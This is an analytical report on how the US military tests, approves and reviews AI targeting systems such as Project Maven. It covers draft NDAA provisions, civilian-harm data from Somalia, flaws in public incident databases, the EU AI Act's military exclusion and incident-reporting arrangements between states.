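The House Armed Services Committee's May draft of the House defence bill would speed up the introduction of new models and rewrite the rules for approving them. The bill was still pending in early December 2026.

Section 1512 would create a framework for putting new AI systems on the Pentagon's shared platforms. The target is to do this within 30 days after a system becomes publicly available, but a model that needs longer can have longer. The section covers centrally managed platforms that serve several parts of the department, and excludes those built for a single programme or mission. A general chatbot for staff would clearly qualify. Maven might qualify because the Pentagon wants all the services to use it, but it might be excluded because it is also a programme of its own.

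The framework would have to comply with existing testing rules and would include security tests in which people try to make the model misbehave. It would also include a register of each system's versions and performance, which would help investigators find every unit with a faulty version. Officials could reuse earlier security approvals to save time. This makes sense for a server or a login system, but an old approval doesn't show how often a new model mislabels lorries.

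The section's main weakness is that it measures only speed. The Pentagon's AI office would have to measure how long it takes to evaluate, authorise, deploy and update systems, and report each year on progress towards the 30-day objective, but it would not have to report how many faults appeared after deployment. If Congress judges the office only by speed, the office will probably become faster, whether or not its tests remain good. Adding the number of models that the Pentagon later restricted or withdrew would show Congress failures as well as speed.

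Section 1513 would give the Secretary one year to revise Directive 3000.09 and related policies. The revised rules would also cover AI that supports or materially influences decisions about force, including software that develops targets, which would close the largest gap in the directive. They would have to require testing in proportion to the risk, records for auditors, ways for operators to override a system, and periodic review of systems already in use. Until 2032, Congress would get a report twice a year on which systems the Pentagon had approved, restricted or suspended.

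According to the committee's summary, the policies would include "rapid revalidation", meaning a quick new check after a change. The bill itself calls for procedures for "rapidly fielding capabilities" after material changes to software, models, data or operational context. Fielding a system means putting it into use, which is possible without checking it again. The clause on testing reduces this danger, but Congress could remove the doubt by writing "rapidly revalidating and fielding".

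### Speed and review

One argument for testing repaired models quickly is that units must keep using the faulty one or do without until testing ends. An enemy that changes its camouflage every few weeks can make a model obsolete before a six-month review is over. Senator Joni Ernst told a hearing in May 2026 that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace Directive 3000.09 "was not designed to contemplate". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from Iran, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

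Hegseth applied this argument to defences against drones in a memorandum of 28 September. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes its main rules. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Lawyers should finish weapon reviews within 10 days of getting the information they need. Officials will issue temporary or conditional approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, and must sign an explanation if they reject a request. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

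These rules are reasonable for a base under attack by drones, where doing nothing can also kill people. Temporary approvals are particularly useful because they let a force limit a system to one place and a few weeks while testing continues. But the memorandum forbids a service from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. If people discover an old fault in an unchanged system, as in Kwik's two examples, a programme office could argue that nothing has changed. The rule should allow a new review whenever there is new evidence of danger.

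The argument for review is that a fast update can spread a bad model version to every headquarters on the same day, whereas a careless analyst affects one target list. Minab also showed the danger of hurrying the people who check targets. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for the final defence bill to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations. The two chambers may not agree easily. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) found the House more favourable to industry and innovation, and the Senate at times more rigid.

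Much of the conflict between speed and testing disappears if the deadline depends on the kind of change. A commander should be able to withdraw or restrict a model immediately, without a review, because an unnecessary restriction is easy to reverse. Staff can correct a false database entry the same day. A retrained targeting model should wait for regression tests and an independent test, and 30 days is enough if testers already have thousands of cases with known answers. Otherwise, they will spend most of the month collecting them. Funding test sets would therefore speed up changes more than setting another deadline.

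The Pentagon has begun to automate part of this work. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* reports that a software instruction that took effect on 8 September connects operational evaluation to the automated systems that build and deliver software. A regression test can then run every time a programmer changes the code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that the instruction also requires human approval of AI-written changes to safety-critical functions. Findings from incidents still have to reach the people who maintain the tests.

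### Whether armed forces learn

Scholars usually explain military accidents with either Perrow's theory of normal accidents or the theory of high reliability organisations, such as aircraft carrier crews, which have few accidents despite dangerous work. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, thinks both are useful but neglect how armed forces buy software. The military often hands development to contractors and gives the software's future users little say in it. *Machine Failing* therefore looks for the causes of an accident in design decisions made long before it, as well as in the crew's actions.

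The USS John S. McCain collision supports this view. Sailors could have told the designers that they preferred physical throttles, but the Navy asked them only after ten people had died. Its later decision to install physical throttles shows that an armed force can respond to an accident by changing its equipment as well as its training. However, the Navy took about two years to announce the change and scheduled the first installations for 2020. Similar software remains a concern because, as Ding points out, an accident at sea is one of the likelier ways for a conflict between the United States and China to begin.

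A few well-known accidents can't show how much involving users earlier would reduce the risk. A stronger test would compare the number of later faults across many software projects, some with regular user trials and some without. The Pentagon may soon have material for such a comparison. Its office for unmanned systems is to try out a purchasing process that connects operators, developers and manufacturers, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The process also emphasises rapid testing and fielding, so its benefit may depend on whether developers have time to act on what operators tell them.

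Lessons from one AI purchase often fail to reach the next. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) found that the federal agencies it reviewed did not regularly collect and share what they had learned from buying AI. The review covered 13 purchases, including some by the Pentagon, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. Officials said they had trouble finding technical experts to judge contractors' proposals and understanding the costs.

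In April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to share what they learn about acquiring AI through a central repository. The Pentagon and three other agencies were not ready to do so because their policies did not require anyone to collect lessons systematically, according to Nextgov's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026). All four accepted the recommendations, but that does not guarantee they will carry them out. The Pentagon's civilian-harm plan, for example, remains unfinished.

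GAO's review covered AI purchasing, not combat failures, but contracts affect what a force can do after a failure. If a contract doesn't provide access to logs and the rights to test new versions and modify the software, investigators may find the cause of a failure but be unable to fix it. ExecutiveGov reports that the September software instruction requires contracts to secure enough rights for long-term maintenance and modification. A force could check whether it is learning from incidents by counting how many new ones repeat a failure it had already recorded as fixed.

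## Review by outsiders and between states

People outside an armed force can often establish that a strike killed civilians, and sometimes who carried it out, but they rarely learn what the software recommended. Their counts of civilian deaths also differ widely from official ones. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that declared or likely American strikes there have killed between 91 and 167 civilians since 2007, while US forces had confirmed five deaths.

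### What outsiders can find without the logs

For Somalia, Airwars gathers claims from news media, military statements, human rights groups, Somali social media and US replies to freedom of information requests. *Back Again* (2023), a legal study that used this data, counted 329 likely US airstrikes against al-Qaeda or al-Shabaab, an armed Islamist group. US Africa Command (AFRICOM) had claimed 245 of them. Airwars also grades the evidence for each report of civilian harm. Its estimate of 91 to 167 deaths comes from 37 incidents in which it judged the reporting fair or US forces had confirmed the harm. If it counted all 99 alleged incidents, the range would be 244 to 407.

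Weapon fragments can narrow down who was responsible for a strike. In May 2026 a strike in Puntland, in northern Somalia, killed a pregnant woman and three of her children. *Probe Ties Turkish Missile to Somalia Strike* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that analysts recognised a Turkish guided bomb from photographs of the fragments and thought a Bayraktar TB2 drone had probably dropped it. Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Somalia's federal government all fly that drone over Somalia, and none of them answered when journalists asked whose it was. Identifying the operator would not have explained why the target was chosen, and the fragments could not show that either.

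Outside evidence sometimes changes an official finding. The Intercept (2020) reported that AFRICOM was reassessing several allegations because of what Airwars had submitted. In a report required by Congress and made public in August 2026, the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Airwars had documented the Yemen campaign strike by strike.

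The military can also find outside evidence too weak. AFRICOM confirmed that it had bombed the area around Jamaame, in southern Somalia, on 14 and 15 November 2025. But it decided that reports of 10 to 12 civilian deaths did not show that American strikes had more likely than not caused them, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*. AFRICOM did not say whether it had interviewed victims or hospital staff. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency had recorded 12 civilian deaths in the area, but these were from 16 to 18 November and during ground fighting as well as airstrikes, so its figures do not establish whether American strikes caused the reported deaths either.

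Outsiders now have less official information to check their work against. AFRICOM stopped releasing casualty estimates in spring 2025 and called the pause temporary, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026). It was still withholding them in December 2026, when *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) reported on its latest strikes.

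### Maven's arrival in Somalia

In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published a study of what happened to civilians in Somalia after Project Maven's image recognition arrived there. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) takes the arrival date, December 2017, from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, and compares the two years before it with the two years after. The first three rows of the table come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the full article, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row is derived from them.

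| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were many more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike for about 19.

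The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31), but the rise could be due to chance. If the risk had been the same in both periods, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear roughly a quarter of the time.

Several other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement that commanders have near certainty that no civilian would be harmed. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who led special operations forces in Africa until June 2017, told The Intercept (2019) that the command then carried out strikes it would not have carried out before. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. In 2019 AFRICOM attributed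 the additional strikes to its Somali partners becoming more capable and finding more targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019).

AFRICOM's figures also suggest that the surge began before Maven arrived. The command counted 35 strikes in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 28 in the first months of 2019, a total of 110. Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* quotes an AFRICOM statement that gives the same total for the period since June 2017. All 35 of the 2017 strikes therefore seem to have taken place between June and December, at five a month, compared with about four a month in 2018. Shabibi's "before" period combines more than a year under the stricter rules with about nine months under the looser ones, so the comparison partly measures the change of rules.

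This design cannot show that Maven caused the deaths. Nobody outside the military knows which strikes used it, because that information is classified, and Shabibi concedes that establishing AI's role across enough cases is "nigh impossible". Maven may still have contributed. One of its purposes was to find more targets, and even software that never mislabels anything can increase civilian deaths by increasing the number of strikes.

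According to Manson's book, the first generation of Maven's models had a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there.

The Intercept published the study as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The headline gets the order of events right, but many readers will take it to mean that AI caused the rise. The article also argues that there is no evidence for the claim that Maven reduced harm. These numbers provide none, but they could hardly have revealed a reduction, because total deaths could have risen with the number of strikes even if the software had saved some people.

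The article included no reply from the Pentagon. Palantir answered in general terms that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". In 2019, AFRICOM said that none of its 110 strikes had injured or killed a civilian, but it later had to revise that claim.

The study's best evidence about AI is a single case from Syria. In October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed near the village of Barisha, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. If Manson's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake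 would have been in deciding who was inside. Barakat could describe the attack within weeks, but Maven's part in it became public only in 2026.

### What public databases miss and get wrong

Public incident databases rely mostly on the press, and automated ones can misread it. The OECD's monitor uses AI to summarise and classify news articles. Its summary in *US Military AI Use Causes Civilian Casualties and Raises Global Security Risks* attributes more than 160 civilian deaths in Iran to "an AI-enabled target recognition error". Judging by the number, these are probably the deaths at the school in Minab. Later reporting did not establish a recognition error there, and the fullest account describes an outdated database entry.

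The entry also contradicts itself. Its explanation of the classification is about a different subject, a contract for software that finds mines in the Strait of Hormuz. Because that article reported no harm, the AI classifier labelled the event a hazard, even though the summary directly above gives the number of dead. The OECD marks the text as AI-generated and warns that it does not represent the organisation's official views, but a researcher who downloads thousands of entries may never read the warning. That researcher would count Minab as a recognition error when searching for such errors, and might miss it when searching only for incidents.

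Repetition can make a claim look better supported than it is. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, an entry in another public register, retells the Barisha case from the Airwars and Intercept report, so both accounts come from one investigation.

Reports about Anduril, an American maker of drones and other autonomous weapons, show both problems. In November 2025 Reuters and The Wall Street Journal reported that its systems had failed in military tests and in combat. Altius drones crashed, unmanned boats stopped responding during a Navy exercise, and an anti-drone system caused a fire. Navy personnel warned that people could die if the boats' faults weren't fixed. Ukrainian forces stopped using some of the company's drones because they crashed and were vulnerable to jamming. The OECD's monitor lists more than 30 articles under *Anduril's AI-Powered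 Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat*, most of them reprints or rewrites of those few reports. It classified the same Reuters story as a hazard on Yahoo Finance and as an incident in U.S. News & World Report.

Anduril replied that failures are part of development. That is a fair answer for the tests, since a company that never crashes a prototype probably isn't testing it hard enough, but a weaker one for drones that soldiers in Ukraine were already relying on. The press reports also leave the causes largely unexplained. A drone can crash because of its engine, its radio link or ordinary software, but the monitor treats any crash as an AI malfunction because the drone as a whole is an AI system. Engineers at Anduril and in the armed services may know the causes, but a register based on press reports can include them only if someone tells journalists.

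The AI Incident Database's founder expected companies and governments to contribute their own records, but they mostly haven't, according to *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026). A company that writes an honest account of the harm its product caused may have to hand it to the other side in a lawsuit. McGregor advises governments to start with AI security incidents, such as attacks on a model, because governments already collect data on computer vulnerabilities and companies object less. For armed forces this start would be incomplete, because they would record attacks such as a poisoned training set well before they recorded errors such as a model mistaking a family's car for a missile launcher.

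### The military exclusion in EU law

Compulsory reporting reduces the dependence on journalists. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk civilian systems apply, a company that provides such a system must report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The company generally has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, or 10 if someone has died.

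Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company. The Act's preamble gives two main reasons: the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and international law is a more suitable framework for the use of lethal force. The second reason is less persuasive because international law doesn't include a duty to report software failures.

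The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a company sells vehicle-recognition software to both an army and a port, the Act can still apply to the port's use. The company might then have to report an injury at the port but not a death at the front caused by the same fault. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Because the exclusion refers to AI systems, this duty still applies, at least in part, to a model that is also on the civilian market. However, it probably does not extend to an error in a classified headquarters, which the company might never hear about anyway.

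### Sharing between states

One state's software error can look like a deliberate act to another. American forces nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship after an AI system led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target*. The system had combined secret signals intelligence with public data. If the boarding had gone ahead, China would have had to guess whether it was a mistake or a provocation.

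| Arrangement | What states report | Who receives it | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | No incidents | Nobody | No |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | Undecided |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Collisions and other incidents between the two sides' ships and aircraft | The other navy, through its attaché | Yes |
| Horowitz and Scharre's proposal, 2021 | Incidents involving autonomous systems | The other parties | Not in force |
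| US–China channel, 2026 | AI incidents, though the scope is unclear | The other government | Apparently not |

The United States drafted the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. By September 2024, 54 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. Under the declaration, as West (2024) describes it in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, a state's own defence personnel should be able to audit its military AI, and the people who use or approve a system should understand its limits. Canada and Portugal lead a working group that is turning these principles into practical guidance.

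West argues that existing law on the responsibility of commanders and states is sufficient if commanders have predictable systems, proper training and discipline. But a commander can't judge how predictable a system is without knowing how it has failed elsewhere. Many of the endorsing states are allies that may buy the same software. The working group could therefore recommend that they share incident summaries, which they could do without a treaty.

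The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

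Even a binding instrument might not cover the cases that matter most here. The definition in the talks requires a single system that both selects and attacks a target, so it leaves out Maven, which recommends targets to people. The experts could still require states to report failures of the weapons it does cover. States would probably agree to that more easily than to a ban, because they would not have to give up any weapon.

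The Incidents at Sea Agreement is the best working precedent. By 1972 American and Soviet warships regularly followed each other closely enough to risk a collision. The two governments agreed to keep their ships clear of each other and not to stage mock attacks, for example by aiming guns at a passing vessel. Each navy had to tell the other's naval attaché about collisions and other incidents, and officers from both sides met every year to review them. The officers could settle most complaints there without involving politicians or the press. Dangerous encounters still happened, and in 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea.

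Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021). States would agree on how such systems should behave near other countries' forces and would exchange information after an incident, so that each could better tell whether a system had malfunctioned or followed orders. The idea suits drones and unmanned ships because they meet foreign forces in the same waters and airspace as the crews covered by the 1972 agreement did.

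Software errors, however, are harder to deal with than collisions. Both captains know when their ships have nearly collided, but only one side knows whether a model's error sent its ship off course. A state would have to volunteer information that the other side might never discover. It could also pass off a deliberate attack as a malfunction. Hashes deposited before the incident, as Altmann suggests for weapon records, could show that a government had not invented the fault afterwards, but not that it had recorded the original logs honestly.

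On 25 September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, along with a regular dialogue, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The agreement appears to be a political commitment, not a treaty. It is unclear which events count, how quickly a government must report them and whether military systems are included. The merchant ship case would be a good test of any definition of an incident. A channel limited to incidents that caused actual harm would exclude it because nobody boarded the ship, although China would have had good reason to want an explanation.

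### Between full secrecy and full disclosure

Published findings can help an enemy, and a government that admits an error to another state gives that state material for propaganda or a legal claim. But secrecy also hurts the armed force. AFRICOM had to retract a claim that it had harmed nobody, which makes its later denials harder to believe even when they are correct.

Much of the information outsiders need isn't sensitive. For example, Shabibi's study did not have data on whether Maven had helped to find the target in each of the 153 later strikes. Those strikes are at least six years old and the models have long been obsolete, so an enemy could probably do little with this information. Researchers could use it to compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, and the result might favour the software.

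For current operations, disclosing only whether AI supported a strike would no longer be enough, because the answer would nearly always be yes. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026). A useful public summary would state what the software did (for example, detected an object, ranked a target or estimated civilian harm), whether its output was wrong, how many civilians died and what the military has changed. It could leave out the sensor, the confidence threshold and the exact conditions that caused the model's error.

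Independent reviewers also have to check that the summary does not mislead. Reviewers with security clearances can read the full file and publish only their conclusions, much as METR's reviewers did at OpenAI. The terms of that review excluded the model's training, so a military agreement should let reviewers investigate any possible cause of the incident and should require a public list of anything the command refused to show them. The reviewers should not depend on the command for their next contract.

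Hudson criticises the lack of any rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. A pause in all use of Maven would be hard for a force at war to accept, and might lead hurried staff to work by hand from the same old database. A narrower pause is more realistic. After Minab, for instance, Centcom could have suspended strikes on every target whose record nobody had confirmed for several years, while continuing the rest.

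Delayed release can protect secrets that lose their value over time, but without a fixed date, the delay can last until someone leaks the file. The Pulitzer Center (2023) describes how The Intercept published a Pentagon investigation of a drone strike in Somalia five years after the 2018 strike killed a woman and a child. A better rule would require the release of a summary 90 days after a strike and the full report two years after it. If the command wanted a longer delay because the weakness still existed, it would have to persuade the cleared reviewers, who could also ask why nobody had fixed it.
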